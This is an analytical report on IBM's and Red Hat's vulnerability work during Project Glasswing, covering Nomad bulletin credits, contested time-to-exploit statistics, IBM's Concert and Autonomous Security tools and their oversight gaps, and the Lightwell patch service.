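The withdrawal also removed a way of checking Anthropic's account. On 7 May, Anthropic committed to a fingerprint of the report, a string of characters calculated from its text. Anyone with the text can repeat the calculation to confirm that Anthropic has not altered it since. Anthropic has kept the fingerprint online but now withholds the text.

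### Other fixes credited to AI

IBM published three more Nomad bulletins on 8 July, and none of them credits an AI model:

- Volkan Kutal reported the most severe flaw, which scored 8.7. IBM's *Nomad vulnerable to sandbox escape in Docker task driver* (2026) explains that a program could get out of its container, a sealed-off environment, and read or change files on the machine.
- Deniz Onur Duzgun reported a flaw that scored 7.7 and could expose the credentials of other programs on the same machine, according to IBM's *Nomad Docker driver Linux host namespace bypass* (2026).
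- George Chen reported a flaw that scored 4.2. It let a user with permission in one part of a cluster delete another part's claim to a volume, as IBM's *Nomad vulnerable to cross-namespace host volume claim deletion* (2026) describes.

Chen's flaw was in dynamic host volumes, as was the one reported with Claude. IBM lists all three as affecting versions from 0.4.1 onwards, so they were presumably in the code when Claude searched it. Claude may have missed them. But Anthropic says it has many confirmed flaws that it has not yet had the capacity to report, and it puts the most severe first, which could explain why it had not reported Chen's.

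HashiCorp has mostly credited named people for flaws in its other products as well. HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2026-25* (2026) credits four named researchers for eight flaws in Consul, which connects programs across a network, and HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2026-35* (2026) credits one of them for another. According to HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2026-16* (2026), Vipin Chaudhary reported a flaw in Vault, which stores passwords and keys. HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2026-24* (2026) is the exception, crediting one of its two flaws to "an internal HashiCorp team" without mentioning how the team found it.

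These bulletins and the three on Nomad cover 15 flaws, and none of them credits AI. They are only seven of the 27 vulnerability bulletins that HashiCorp issued between 1 July and 8 October, so one of the others may credit AI. HashiCorp has been issuing bulletins more often. The Nomad bulletin of 12 May was its 15th of the year, and by 13 October it had reached number 45, counting a few administrative notices. More people searching with AI would explain the increase, but so would a more thorough internal review after the takeover.

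The credits for IBM's other products are no more informative. By June, IBM had thanked seven researchers and organisations in *News & Alerts* for reports in 2026, and neither Anthropic nor Claude was among them. The list also omitted Denkiewicz, whom IBM had credited in its own bulletin a few weeks earlier. IBM names only people who agree to it, so the list is a poor guide to who has found flaws.

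According to CIRCL, none of the ten most common credits in CVE records that mention IBM names an AI model. One of them is just "IBM", which appears in 58 advisories. IBM's staff might use this sort of credit for a flaw they found with the Preview, and nobody outside the company could tell that the Preview was involved. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, had a similar difficulty when it searched all CVE records for the word "Anthropic". Only 40 of the 75 records it found credited Anthropic or researchers affiliated with it. The rest concerned matters such as flaws in Anthropic's own tools.

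Red Hat has said even less than its parent company. In *Navigating Mythos and Project Glasswing Findings*, a customer Q&A online in May, it declined to comment on whether it was taking part in Glasswing or using the model. It said it had "yet to identify any confirmed significant vulnerabilities in Red Hat's environments". It also said it handles flaws the same way regardless of how they are found, so its advisories need not mention AI even when AI found the flaw.

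Anthropic's public list of 2 November has no projects belonging to IBM, HashiCorp or Red Hat, but it includes software that Red Hat packages for its customers. The entries include two high-severity flaws in the Linux kernel that let an ordinary user take control of a machine, and a critical one in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. The original project keeps the credit for finding such flaws, even though Red Hat has to supply the fix to its own customers.

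## 19 May 2026: IBM announces its part in Project Glasswing

A week after it fixed the Nomad flaw, IBM described its own work with Claude Mythos Preview in a press release, a post by its enterprise security executive Jamie Thomas, and an article on its news site that quotes the post and includes an interview with Mark Hughes.

Besides hardening its own products, IBM said it was sending patches upstream (to the open-source projects that own the code), reporting flaws through coordinated disclosure and sharing good practice with other members. An upstream patch protects everyone who uses the package, not just IBM's customers. It also saves IBM from having to reapply a private fix to every new version.

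The same press release advertised IBM's security products, which its headline described as "Strengthened by Ongoing Project Glasswing Work". IBM did not claim that the products run on the Preview, though a customer could easily conclude that they do. Rob Thomas, the head of software, talked about the tools for clients first, then introduced the Glasswing work with the word "Separately".

### When IBM joined

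IBM gave no joining date in any of the three documents. Open Source For You's *IBM Joins Project Glasswing Amid 10,000+ Flaw Discovery* dates IBM's membership to 19 May, but that is the date of the announcement. IBM described fixes it had already made and shared by then, so it must have started earlier.

Anthropic had not named IBM at the launch on 7 April. The next day Charles, a customer on a mailing list for users of IBM's midrange computers, called the absence "a bit concerning" and wondered whether Anthropic had left IBM off the list. That was possible, since Anthropic had not named most of the organisations with access. On 9 April, IBM's Rob Thomas attributed the description of the Preview's abilities to Anthropic, as either an outsider or a member who had agreed to keep quiet might have done.

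If IBM began at the launch, it had six weeks before the announcement. Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, so six weeks was long enough for a first round of fixes but very little time to search all the software IBM sells.

Charles also supposed that IBM i and z/OS, the operating systems of IBM's midrange and mainframe computers, were in little danger because their source code is closed. This is only partly reassuring, because Anthropic expected members to use the Preview on compiled programs too. IBM's membership could matter most for closed code, because Anthropic could search Nomad's public code without IBM's help but would need IBM to provide the source of z/OS. IBM did not say whether it had searched that source with the Preview.

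### From scan to release

Jamie Thomas listed IBM's tools and principles without following a flaw through them. The order below is the usual one.

A product first goes through conventional scanners. Software composition analysis lists the outside packages in the product and checks their versions against databases of known vulnerabilities. Static analysis checks the code, without running it, for risky patterns such as a user's text ending up in a file path, which was the mistake in Nomad. Dynamic analysis runs the program and tests how it responds to different inputs. IBM also scans container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run, and searches for passwords and keys that developers accidentally left in code.

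Composition analysis cannot find zero-days because vulnerability databases don't list them yet. Static analysis tends to raise false alarms, and dynamic analysis catches only the problems that its inputs trigger.

AI models can fill some of these gaps. A model can read several parts of a program together, work out what the developers intended and suggest a sequence of steps that would break it. IBM said it had applied the Preview and other models to detection, software development and repair, but did not say which of these the Preview was used for.

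IBM then ranks the findings by risk, though Thomas did not explain how. A CVSS score alone would not be enough, since it does not reflect how much a particular customer depends on the software.

Developers have to check that a patch removes the flaw and breaks nothing else. IBM uses Bob, its AI coding assistant, to automate tests and build test harnesses, which run a program under controlled conditions, feed it inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Each backport needs its own tests, so automating them could save IBM more time than finding flaws faster would. However, an AI-written test may repeat a misunderstanding in the patch, especially if the same assistant wrote both.

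Engineers are supposed to catch such mistakes. Thomas named "engineering oversight" as one of IBM's core principles, but also wrote that IBM uses its tools to "automatically triage and remediate vulnerabilities". The post does not specify which decisions need a person's approval.

The Product Security Incident Response Team (PSIRT) handles the release. According to IBM's *Security vulnerability management*, this global team works with the product's developers through discovery, triage, remediation and disclosure. IBM then publishes a bulletin or informs customers by more targeted means. IBM does not confirm a vulnerability until it has finished its analysis and issued a fix or a mitigation, which reduces the danger while the flaw remains, as the Sentinel rule for Nomad did. When the flaw is in someone else's open-source package, the package's maintainers also have to accept a patch.

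Part of this process was still a plan in May. Thomas wrote that IBM "is introducing" AI to help identify threats and "is working to embed" it in software development. Only the passage on scanning, triage and repair describes tools that IBM already used.

### Several models, and what kind of model the Preview is

IBM calls its approach "multi-model", although it includes conventional tools as well as AI. Thomas said IBM chooses among them based on effectiveness, governance and risk controls.

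The case for variety is fairly strong. Different tools miss different flaws, and a second model can check the first one's findings before an engineer spends time on them. Governance includes where a model runs and who can see the code it reads, which matter a great deal for unpublished source code. Having several suppliers also helps when one has to withdraw a model, as Anthropic did in June. Cost presumably matters too, since the Preview was too expensive for checks that a simple scanner can do.

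When tools are used together, outsiders can't see what each one contributed. If a conventional scanner flags a line of code and the Preview shows how to exploit it, the finding could be credited to either. Even a complete count of the flaws IBM fixed would therefore not show how much Glasswing had added.

Thomas called the Preview "a security-focused version of Claude", and IBM's news article placed it in a new category of systems designed for cybersecurity analysis. But Anthropic describes it as a general-purpose model that is strikingly good at security work, and its *Claude Project Glasswing* page calls it the company's "most capable model yet".

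The difference affects how long the defenders' head start could last. If the skill came from specialised training, developers could keep it out of their ordinary models by omitting that training. If it comes with general ability at coding and reasoning, each new general model is likely to have more of it. Later releases support Anthropic's description, since the general-purpose Claude Opus 5.5 outscored Mythos 5.1 on attack tasks with its safeguards off.

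### The 44% rise in attacks on public-facing applications

IBM gave two statistics to show that the work was urgent. One was a 44% one-year rise in the exploitation of public-facing applications, programs that anyone on the internet can reach, such as a company's website or login page.

The figure comes from an annual report by X-Force, IBM's threat intelligence team, published on 25 February. In *2026 X-Force Threat Intelligence Index* (2026), IBM's Limor Kessem explains that the figure compares 2025 with 2024 and is based on the company's incident response and investigations. It therefore doesn't measure the effect of the Preview, which came later.

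The data come from the cases IBM handled, so they may not represent attacks in general. IBM's summaries don't include the number of cases, so the 44% rise could be from 25 incidents to 36, which could easily be chance, or from 2,500 to 3,600. A change in IBM's clients could also have affected the figure.

IBM has also given different explanations for the rise. When it announced the report, IBM (2026) attributed the rise largely to missing authentication controls and to attackers finding vulnerabilities with AI. The highlights of IBM's *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2026* (2026) instead attribute it to supply-chain attacks, in which attackers get in through a supplier or a software package that the victim trusts. Computer Weekly reports that X-Force said, more cautiously, that AI tools "may be driving this trend". These causes can overlap, but IBM published no breakdown, and it mentioned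 only AI in its May article.

The executive summary of IBM's report says AI had made attackers faster without changing their methods, and that basic lapses contributed to many break-ins, including badly configured access controls, weak authentication and incomplete logs. Of the nearly 40,000 vulnerabilities X-Force tracked in 2025, attackers could exploit 56% without logging in. The report still supports faster patching, because exploited vulnerabilities were the most common way in, accounting for 40% of incidents. But a company that left its login controls off would gain more from turning them on than from searching its code with a frontier model.

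### From 23 days to nine hours

The other statistic was Hughes's claim that the average time to exploit a published vulnerability had fallen from 23 days to nine hours in a year. In the interview with IBM's news site, he linked the fall to "using some of these frontier models" but gave no source for the figures.

The numbers match those of the Zero Day Clock, a website created by Sergej Epp, security chief at the software company Sysdig. An anonymous wiki page, *Zero Day Clock*, copies a version of the site's table with averages of 23.2 days for 2025 and nine hours for 2026. The nine-hour figure was circulating among security executives before Hughes spoke. *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026), a briefing from the Cloud Security Alliance, the training organisation SANS and others, cited it from the Clock. Hughes very probably took his figures from the Clock, directly or indirectly.

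Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories* explains the method. For each vulnerability, the Clock calculates:

time to exploit = date of first confirmed exploitation − date of publication in the US National Vulnerability Database

It groups the results by the year in the CVE number, removes the highest and lowest 5%, and averages the rest. It includes only vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, about 1.5% of those published since 2018. An average of nine hours would therefore describe how quickly attackers exploit that small group, not a typical published vulnerability.

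Recent years also look faster than they are, as the Clock acknowledges. On 11 May, a flaw published on 1 January had been public for 130 days, so no flaw published in 2026 could show a longer delay. If attackers first exploit one of these flaws in November, the average will rise. Attackers have had more than seven years to exploit flaws published in 2018, so that year's average can include much longer delays.

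The 2026 sample was small as well. The table in Zero Day Clock's *Methodology*, which accompanies an audit of 11 May, has 44 flaws for 2026, compared with 483 for 2025. Removing two from each end leaves 40. If attackers had exploited one of those 40 flaws 15 days later, the average would have been nine hours longer.

The published figure has therefore varied widely. Eight days before IBM's announcement, that table gave an average of 2.4 days for 2026. Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* put it at under 20 hours, and Tom's Hardware at just over a day. IT Brief New Zealand reported that it had reached minus eight hours by 23 July.

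The average can be negative because attackers exploit some flaws before the database publishes them. A flaw exploited ten days before publication and another exploited ten days after it average zero. The Clock therefore does not measure how quickly anyone can turn a published advisory into an exploit, though Hughes used it that way. The median was zero in both 2025 and 2026, so the typical flaw on the Clock's list was under attack by the day of publication.

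In *Zero Day Clock*, a blog post from March, Jericho (2026) raises another problem with the dates, which is that a vendor may announce and patch a flaw days before it appears in the database. If the vendor patches on the first of the month, attackers strike on the fifth and the database publishes on the eighth, the Clock records minus three days and counts a zero-day, although users had a patch four days before the attack. This objection is sound, though Jericho has a reason to find fault because he works on VulnDB, a competing commercial database. VulnDB listed 89 zero-days for 2024, while the Clock listed 320. Jericho also thought that few people tracked exploitation systematically in the Clock's early years, which would distort the long-term trend.

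Other measurements give much longer times. They also start at publication but end when a catalogue lists the flaw as exploited, which can be well after the first attack.

| Source | What it covers | Earlier period | Later period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hughes | Not stated | 23 days on average, a year earlier | 9 hours on average, May 2026 |
| Zero Day Clock, 11 May table | Flaws with confirmed exploitation, grouped by CVE year | 2025: average 21 days, median 0 | 2026: average 2.4 days, median 0 |
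| Rapid7 | New flaws with CVSS scores of 7 or more | 2024: average 61 days, median 8.5 | 2025: average 28.5 days, median 5 |
| VulnCheck | Flaws in its catalogue of known exploitation | Not given | First half of 2026: median 80 days |

The figures from Rapid7, a security company, come from CSO Online's *Patch windows collapse as time-to-exploit accelerates* (2026). They are based on 146 exploited flaws in 2025 and 71 in 2024. Penligent, a security vendor, reported VulnCheck's median.

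VulnCheck's 80 days and the Clock's zero probably differ because they cover different flaws, even though VulnCheck's catalogue provides about three-quarters of the Clock's exploitation dates. The Clock's 2026 group contains only flaws with 2026 CVE numbers. VulnCheck selects flaws by the date it added them to its catalogue, so its figure probably includes old flaws that attackers had only recently started exploiting. Attackers can exploit some new flaws very quickly while still finding uses for old ones, so companies have to patch both.

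Hughes was probably right that the time is shrinking, since Rapid7's average also fell by more than half, but nine hours is not a reliable estimate of it. The Clock also does not support his claim about frontier models, because it records when an attack happened, not what tools the attacker used. Rapid7's average fell before the Preview existed. Anthropic's test in which Mythos wrote a Windows exploit in 31 minutes is better evidence of what such models can do, though it was not an attack on a real company.

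The executives' briefing also warned that faster exploitation had not yet caused a proportional increase in damage, and that many of the worst recent incidents involved stolen credentials, deception or supply-chain attacks. IBM's article left this warning out.

Hughes's advice is better supported than his numbers. He said companies could not just wait for patches and needed their existing security controls to work faster. If attackers often strike before publication, faster patching alone cannot stop them. The advice also suits IBM, which sells such services, including IBM Autonomous Security.

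### What IBM left out

IBM made four claims about its Glasswing work in May and gave no figures for any of them.

| IBM's claim | What outsiders would need to check it |
| --- | --- |
| It was hardening its own products | The products it searched, the flaws it confirmed at each level of severity, and the time from finding to fix |
| It was contributing fixes to open-source projects | A list of the patches, or at least of the projects |
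| It was disclosing flaws in coordination with others | The number of reports, and how many had led to a patch |
| It was sharing findings and best practices with members | The practices, or an account from another member |

IBM also did not give a false-positive rate or say how many flaws it had found with the Preview rather than its other tools. The Nomad fix does not provide this information, because someone outside IBM reported the flaw.

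Other members disclosed more. Mozilla gave the number of flaws it had fixed and the Firefox version containing the fixes. Cloudflare gave a total number of flaws, the share that were serious and a judgement on false positives. Neither account is complete, but outsiders can compare each with later results.

Public CVE records are a poor substitute for such figures. According to the wiki page on the Clock, only three of Mozilla's 271 flaws warranted CVEs. If IBM's internal findings followed a similar pattern, most would never appear in a public database, and counting IBM's bulletins would greatly understate how many flaws it had found.

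IBM had some good reasons for caution. Its policy is to keep a flaw confidential until it has a fix or mitigation, and the programme was six weeks old. Mozilla's main product is a browser that usually updates itself, while many of IBM's customers take weeks to test an update. Attackers might use a count for a named mainframe product to decide where to look while those customers were still exposed.

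But a total across all products would have given attackers almost no useful information. IBM could also have listed the upstream patches that projects had already released, since anyone can read those in the projects' public code. Without a list, outsiders cannot tell which patches came from IBM's work in Glasswing.

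## The tools IBM sells for finding and fixing flaws

In May IBM advertised three products alongside its Glasswing work, mostly for dealing with flaws after they are found. IBM Concert ranks a company's vulnerabilities and helps fix them. Concert Secure Coder checks code as a programmer writes it. IBM Autonomous Security is a consulting service in which AI agents look for weaknesses and respond to attacks.

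### What was new in May

Secure Coder was the newest tool. IBM built it on a new version of the Concert platform, introduced at its Think 2026 conference. IBM's announcement of Secure Coder is undated but discusses Anthropic's results from April, so the product was probably no more than a few weeks old on 19 May.

The other tools were older. IBM had introduced Concert in May 2024, with security risk as its first use (IBM, 2024). On 15 April 2026, eight days after Anthropic launched Glasswing, IBM launched Autonomous Security and a service that assesses how ready a company is for attacks using frontier models (IBM, 2026). One component of Autonomous Security, the Autonomous Threat Operations Machine (ATOM), had launched a year earlier with a promise of "minimal human intervention" (IBM, 2025). IBM used the same phrase in 2026 for Autonomous Security as a whole.

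IBM doesn't say in its documentation for these products that any of them uses Mythos. It builds Concert on watsonx, its own AI platform. In the Secure Coder announcement, IBM treats Mythos as one of many possible sources of findings that Concert can take in and rank. In a later post about Concert, IBM mentions "IBM Research's work with Mythos" as evidence of how quickly AI now finds flaws, but that mention doesn't identify a product that runs on the model.

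Customers who buy these tools therefore shouldn't expect them to have the Preview's capabilities. Secure Coder may catch new mistakes in the customer's own code, but Concert depends on someone else to find zero-days in other companies' software.

### Concert: from scan to patch

Large companies have far more known flaws than they can fix at once. One IBM team received 1,000 to 2,000 CVEs a night from its scanner, according to IBM's *Accelerating CVE management at scale with gen AI*. Concert is meant to show such a team which to fix first.

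Concert starts by building a map of a company's applications. IBM's *Automated patch management* lists Concert's sources as vulnerability scanners, infrastructure monitors, application inventories and the CVE database. According to an IBM training lab, Concert also reads software bills of materials, which list the packages in each application, and records the access points through which users and other systems connect.

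Concert then gives each flaw a risk score that takes into account how the affected systems depend on one another, how important they are to the business, how sensitive their data is and whether attackers are exploiting the flaw. IBM treats the formula as proprietary, so customers cannot recalculate a Concert score the way anyone can recalculate the 8.8 that HashiCorp gave the Nomad flaw.

The clearest account of what Concert does by itself is another training lab, IBM's *Vulnerability Patch Workflow*, in which students patch a Linux server:

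1. Concert compares a scan of the server with the vendor's security advisories and proposes a patch.
2. It asks for approval. For an operating system patch, it opens a ticket in ServiceNow, a system for managing IT requests, and lists the CVEs that the patch would fix. For a change to an application's code, it opens a pull request, a proposed edit that developers review before accepting.
3. A person approves the ticket by setting it to "In Progress" or rejects it by setting it to "Canceled".
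4. Concert detects the approval and schedules the patch for a maintenance window, a period in which the company accepts interruptions.
5. Concert installs the patch using Ansible, Red Hat's automation tool, and marks the job a success.

A person has to approve the change once, and Concert handles the remaining steps. In the lab, one student requests the patch, approves it and then starts the installation manually instead of waiting for the scheduled date. That is reasonable in a classroom, but a company that wants a second person to check each change, or to enforce its maintenance windows, has to set up its permissions to require this.

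Automatic installation works mainly for operating systems. IBM's product page lists Windows Server, Red Hat and other Linux systems as supported, and patching for containers and programming-language environments as planned. The page may be out of date, because the lab also includes Docker, which runs containers, and the web server Tomcat. A flaw in a package inside a company's own application usually needs a code change, and Concert can only propose one.

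### Secure Coder: repairs in the editor

Secure Coder runs inside a programmer's code editor. According to IBM, it looks for vulnerable code, exposed passwords and keys, unsafe settings, and packages with known CVEs. One screenshot shows it flagging a cookie that a browser might send over an unencrypted connection, where an eavesdropper could steal it. Another shows a report from Kubescape, an existing open-source scanner, so at least some of the detection seems to come from conventional tools.

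For each problem, Secure Coder suggests a repair and explains it, or recommends a safer version of the package. It ranks problems by their likely effect on the business and sends its findings to Concert.

It is unclear how much code the tool changes without a developer's approval. IBM promised "automatic remediations as code is written" in its press release, while its product page lists "controlled auto-resolve options" without explaining the controls. Unapproved changes are less risky in an editor than on a live server because the code has not yet reached any users, and colleagues and automated tests can still catch a bad repair.

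Fixing a flaw at this stage is also much easier than fixing it later, because nobody has to write an advisory or test a backport, and no customer is waiting for the fix. But Secure Coder mainly helps with code that someone is working on, so it does little for old code that nobody opens.

### Autonomous Security and the April assessment

Autonomous Security has three parts, which IBM describes as a continuous loop. The Autonomous Risk Governance Orchestrator (ARGO) assesses a company's risks and its compliance with rules. A family of Autonomous Defense Agents (ADA) enforces security policies and tightens settings. ATOM looks for attacks and responds to them. The agents take in activity records from devices, networks, cloud systems, user accounts and applications, and operate through the customer's existing security tools, including those from other vendors.

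According to a 2025 IBM brochure, ATOM handles an alert by writing an investigation plan and dividing the work among other agents. It assesses how serious the threat is once they return their results, usually within seconds. It can then start a response or pass its results to a person for approval.

The possible responses include cutting a device off from the network, blocking a connection and disabling a user's account. IBM calls these responses "predefined", which suggests that customers decide in advance what the agents may do. However, IBM doesn't list any actions that always need approval. For software vulnerabilities, the agents only identify the affected systems and recommend a repair, and Lightwell can supply tested patches.

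Letting software contain an attack without waiting for approval makes sense because an intruder can do a lot of damage while an analyst reads a ticket, and reconnecting a device is usually easy. Mistakes can still be serious, for example if an agent disables the account that a bank's payment system uses. IBM acknowledges in *How agentic AI enables an autonomous SOC with minimal human involvement* that fully autonomous security operations centres are "yet to be realized".

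The April assessment is a consulting service and doesn't itself fix anything. IBM and its partners look for security gaps, weak policies, AI-related risks and routes an attacker could take. The customer gets a prioritised list of remedies, including temporary protections for flaws that have no patch. IBM also points out where the customer could automate more of its security, which may be good advice, but IBM has a commercial interest in giving it because it sells the automation.

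### A hypothetical case: one flaw in 40 applications

The case below is invented, and it uses a simple scoring rule because IBM does not publish its own.

Suppose a company finds that 40 of its applications use a package with a flaw that scores 9.8 on CVSS. Three of the applications face the internet, and the other 37 are reachable only from inside the company. A second flaw, scoring 7.5, affects one other application, which also faces the internet. The team can repair four applications a day, so it needs 11 days for all 41.

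The rule subtracts three points if an application is internal. Check Point's *Risk Calculation* describes a similar method in another vendor's product, which lowers the risk score by a constant amount when the public has limited or no access to the network.

| Applications | CVSS | Score with exposure | Repaired, by CVSS alone | Repaired, by exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 public, first flaw | 9.8 | 9.8 | Between days 1 and 10 | Day 1 |
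| 1 public, second flaw | 7.5 | 7.5 | Day 11 | Day 1 |
| 37 internal, first flaw | 9.8 | 6.8 | Between days 1 and 10 | Days 2 to 11 |

CVSS alone gives all 40 applications with the first flaw the same score, 9.8, so it gives the team no reason to start with the three public ones. If the team repairs the 40 in random order, it will finish the last public one on day 8 on average. The second flaw comes last, although anyone on the internet can reach it.

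Adding up the days that each public application waits for its repair gives a total of 27.5 on average under CVSS alone:

3 × 5.5 + 11 = 27.5

Ranking by exposure reduces the total to 4 with the same amount of work, but the internal applications wait about 0.6 days longer on average.

The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of exposure ranking, because a sensible team would probably start with its public applications anyway, and CVSS has optional settings for local conditions. A person could also do this ranking by hand for 40 applications and one serious flaw. A tool like Concert should be most useful when there are thousands of flaws and someone would otherwise have to keep track of every application's packages and connections.

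Exposure is only one factor. In *Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) vs. risk*, Red Hat argues that a company should also consider existing protections, such as a firewall that blocks suspicious traffic. An internal payroll system may deserve attention before a public page listing opening hours. Intruders who get past the first defences can also reach internal applications, so the 37 still need repairs.

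In this case, Concert would find the 40 applications from their software bills of materials and identify the three public ones from their access points. Because the flaw is in a package inside the applications, Concert would open pull requests for developers to review. It could open all 40 on the first day, but the developers would still have to test and release each new version, so the limit of four a day might not change much. Secure Coder could warn any programmer about to add the package to another application, and the agents in Autonomous Security could watch the three public ones for signs of an attack.

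### How well the tools perform

The published results for these tools come from IBM and its business partners, and no one seems to have tested the tools independently. The main results for Concert compare the same team's work before and after it started using the product.

| Team | Measure | Before | With Concert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deutsche Telekom, 2025 pilot | Median time to patch a critical vulnerability | 80 hours | 8 hours |
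| Deutsche Telekom, 2025 pilot | Time to patch one server | 90 minutes | At most 20 minutes |
| IBM's online services team | Weekly work on CVEs | Nearly 90 hours | About 10 hours |
| IBM's Concert developers | Work to triage about 200 CVEs | More than 8 person-weeks | 6 person-weeks |

The Deutsche Telekom pilot is the strongest evidence, because it comes from a customer and measures how quickly patches were installed. IBM (2025) announced the results in July 2025, ten months before the Glasswing announcement. According to a brochure from the distributor Ingram Micro, Deutsche Telekom tested Concert on a varied set of servers and automated the whole process within 12 days.

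IBM did not say how many servers or vulnerabilities the pilot covered or when it started counting the hours, and the pilot had no comparison group. Ordinary scripts might have saved much of the same time without AI, since Concert used existing tools such as Ansible to install the patches.

IBM has also overstated the results. IBM's *Lab Summary* reports a 78% reduction in the time per server, from 90 minutes to 20. But on the product page for Concert Protect, the security part of the platform, IBM credits Deutsche Telekom with "78% lower patching costs". Those costs include software, testing and staff, so they would not necessarily fall by the same percentage.

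IBM also seems to have treated a drop in the median fix time as an equal drop in risk. The drop from 80 hours to eight is 90%, and IBM's *Application vulnerability management* advertises both a 90% faster fix and "a 90% reduction in risk exposure", with the same footnote for both. Cutting exposure time by 90% would cut risk by 90% only if attacks were spread evenly over that time. Many attacks start before or on the day a flaw becomes public, so the real reduction is probably smaller.

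The two IBM teams had very different results. The online services team saved about 80 hours a week over six weeks, which IBM describes as more than 90% faster. Those figures are based partly on the team's own estimates. The Concert developers saved only about a quarter of their time, according to IBM's *Better CVE management and faster development with AI*, and they had a reason to report large savings because they were testing their own product. How much a customer saves probably depends heavily on how much manual work it was doing before.

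These results measure how fast the ranking is, not whether it is correct. In IBM's largest test of ranking, in August 2025, Concert analysed 874 of the company's internal applications. IBM reports in *Transforming cybersecurity and AI-driven IT operations* that Concert cut low-priority alerts by 67%, but the footnote describes a 67% fall in the number of CVEs classed as Priority 1, which is presumably the most urgent class.

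IBM may mean that CVSS had put many harmless flaws in the top class and Concert moved them down. That would be an improvement only if those flaws were harmless, and IBM does not report checking this, for instance by looking at whether attackers later exploited any of them. IBM says Concert also raised the priority of about 70 CVEs that "posed real risk" despite their lower scores, but it does not explain how it confirmed the risk.

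IBM also says that Concert identified 32% more high-priority vulnerabilities than its older methods. This increase is hard to reconcile with the two-thirds drop in Priority 1, unless IBM defined the two categories differently. In the footnote, IBM refers only to "vulnerabilities", not "high-priority" ones.

There is less evidence on Autonomous Security. IBM says the Peruvian financial group Credicorp achieved an 85% reduction in alerts that needed no action, but Credicorp was also moving its defences to Google's security software, so either change could have caused the reduction. IBM's *Autonomous Threat Operations Machine (ATOM)* reports that ATOM automates 85% of first-level analysts' work. Neither figure measures how often the agents dismissed a real attack or shut out a legitimate user. IBM has published no results for Secure Coder in its announcement or on its product page.

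### How the automation can fail

A wrong ranking is hard to notice because nobody is looking at the flaws it affects. Suppose Concert's records listed one of the three public applications in the example as internal. The team would repair it on day 6 on average, and on day 11 at worst, instead of day 1. Meanwhile, everyone would believe the public applications were safe.

IBM's main safeguard is human review. Users can reject Concert's proposals, and the product records their decisions about CVEs. But reviewers tend to look at the top of a list and miss the dangerous mistakes further down.

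IBM has since added a preview feature that checks whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in the customer's environment. In one demonstration, it reduced more than 5,700 findings to 12. Ranking flaws by this check is better than ranking them by a general severity score, and it would save a lot of work if the check is accurate, but IBM did not say how many of the other findings it had checked by hand. IBM says the feature also looks for attack paths that combine several minor flaws, but gives no figures on how reliably it finds them.

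A patch can also break the program it is meant to protect. Concert's approval step and maintenance windows reduce this risk, since someone who knows the application can refuse a patch or schedule it for a quiet time. But the approver in IBM's lab sees a list of CVEs, which shows why the patch is needed but not what it might break.

After the installation, students in the lab confirm that the patch is on the server. They don't check whether the application still works, and they don't practise undoing the patch. The configuration file puts the server in a group named "canary", the usual term for machines that receive an update first, but the lab has only one server and no later stage. Customers have to add their own tests of the application, or its users may be the first to discover that a patch broke it.

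Excessive permissions are a more serious problem, because Concert can't work without powerful access. In the lab, it stores a private key for logging in to the server and a password for ServiceNow. An attacker who took over Concert might be able to log in to every server it patches. If the ServiceNow account could edit tickets as well as create them, the attacker could also approve changes. The lab also turns off the check that Concert has connected to the right server, which is common in training but would be unwise in a real company.

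Concert has had its own vulnerabilities. Versions 1.0.0 to 2.1.0 contained hard-coded login credentials that a remote attacker could have used, according to CVELogic's *CVE-2025-33089* (2026). In September 2026, stack.watch's *IBM Concert* listed a flaw with a CVSS score of 7.8 that let someone with access to Concert's machine interfere with the commands it runs. Another flaw published that month let a local attacker change Concert's files. IBM had patched the second flaw, and vuln.today found no sign that anyone had exploited it.

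Most large programs have flaws like these, and an attacker would need access to the machine before exploiting the two from September. But IBM itself argues that a CVSS score is a poor guide without context. By that reasoning, a flaw in a tool that can access many servers should get higher priority than the same flaw in an ordinary application.

One way to limit the damage is to give the tool privileged access only when it needs it. In July, Red Hat (2026) described how to do this with Ansible and ServiceNow, the two products that Concert uses in the lab. Before a change begins, ServiceNow checks that someone has approved it and confirms the start and end times, the target systems and the credential involved. The credential then has privileged access only between those times, so a thief who stole it at any other time could do much less with it.

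Red Hat did not design this method specifically for Concert, and IBM's lab uses a permanent key, but customers could presumably use the method with Concert. It would be harder to apply to Autonomous Security, because attacks can come outside approved windows and the agents must be able to disable accounts at any time. The main protection for these agents is a narrow list of predefined actions. IBM's public descriptions don't cover how customers set that list or reverse a mistaken action.

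## May to October 2026: Lightwell, a paid source of open-source fixes

On 28 May 2026, nine days after the Glasswing announcement, IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat announced Lightwell, a subscription service that supplies tested fixes for open-source packages. They committed $5 billion and more than 20,000 engineers to it. A tool like Concert can show a company which flaws to fix first, but the company still needs a patch that works in the version of the package it runs. Lightwell is meant to supply that patch, even for packages that Red Hat has never sold.

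Visa, Mastercard and nine banks, including JPMorganChase, Citi, Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo, signed up as early adopters. According to The Stack's *Red Hat's $5 billion answer to Mythos*, the idea came from customers who had access to Mythos and began to wonder how exposed they were. Red Hat offered to look after the software it already distributed, but the customers wanted the same assurance for every open-source package they used in production. IBM also cited Anthropic's figure of nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source software as a reason for the programme.

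### What the $5 billion covers

IBM has not said what it will spend the $5 billion on or over how many years. Krishna (2026) repeated the figure on 14 July in *Arvind Krishna's Letter to IBM Investors* without giving either detail. In the next paragraph, however, he said IBM would spend more than $10 billion over five years on quantum computing research, equipment, manufacturing, acquisitions and partnerships.

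It is also unclear whether the $5 billion includes the engineers' pay. If it does, that is at most $250,000 per engineer, which might cover a year or two of full-time work, depending on the country. IBM calls the engineers "dedicated" on its product page, but many of them probably worked for IBM or Red Hat already and spend only part of their time on Lightwell. In that case, some of the $5 billion may be money the companies would have spent anyway.

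Subscriptions will recover some of Lightwell's cost. In CRN's *Red Hat CEO Matt Hicks*, Hicks put the price at slightly under $1 million per account for the basic tier, Lightwell Network, and $5 million for the premium tier, Lightwell Clearinghouse. These are presumably yearly prices, since both tiers are annual subscriptions. Hicks said Red Hat set the prices below what even a company that was excellent with AI would have to spend to do the work itself.

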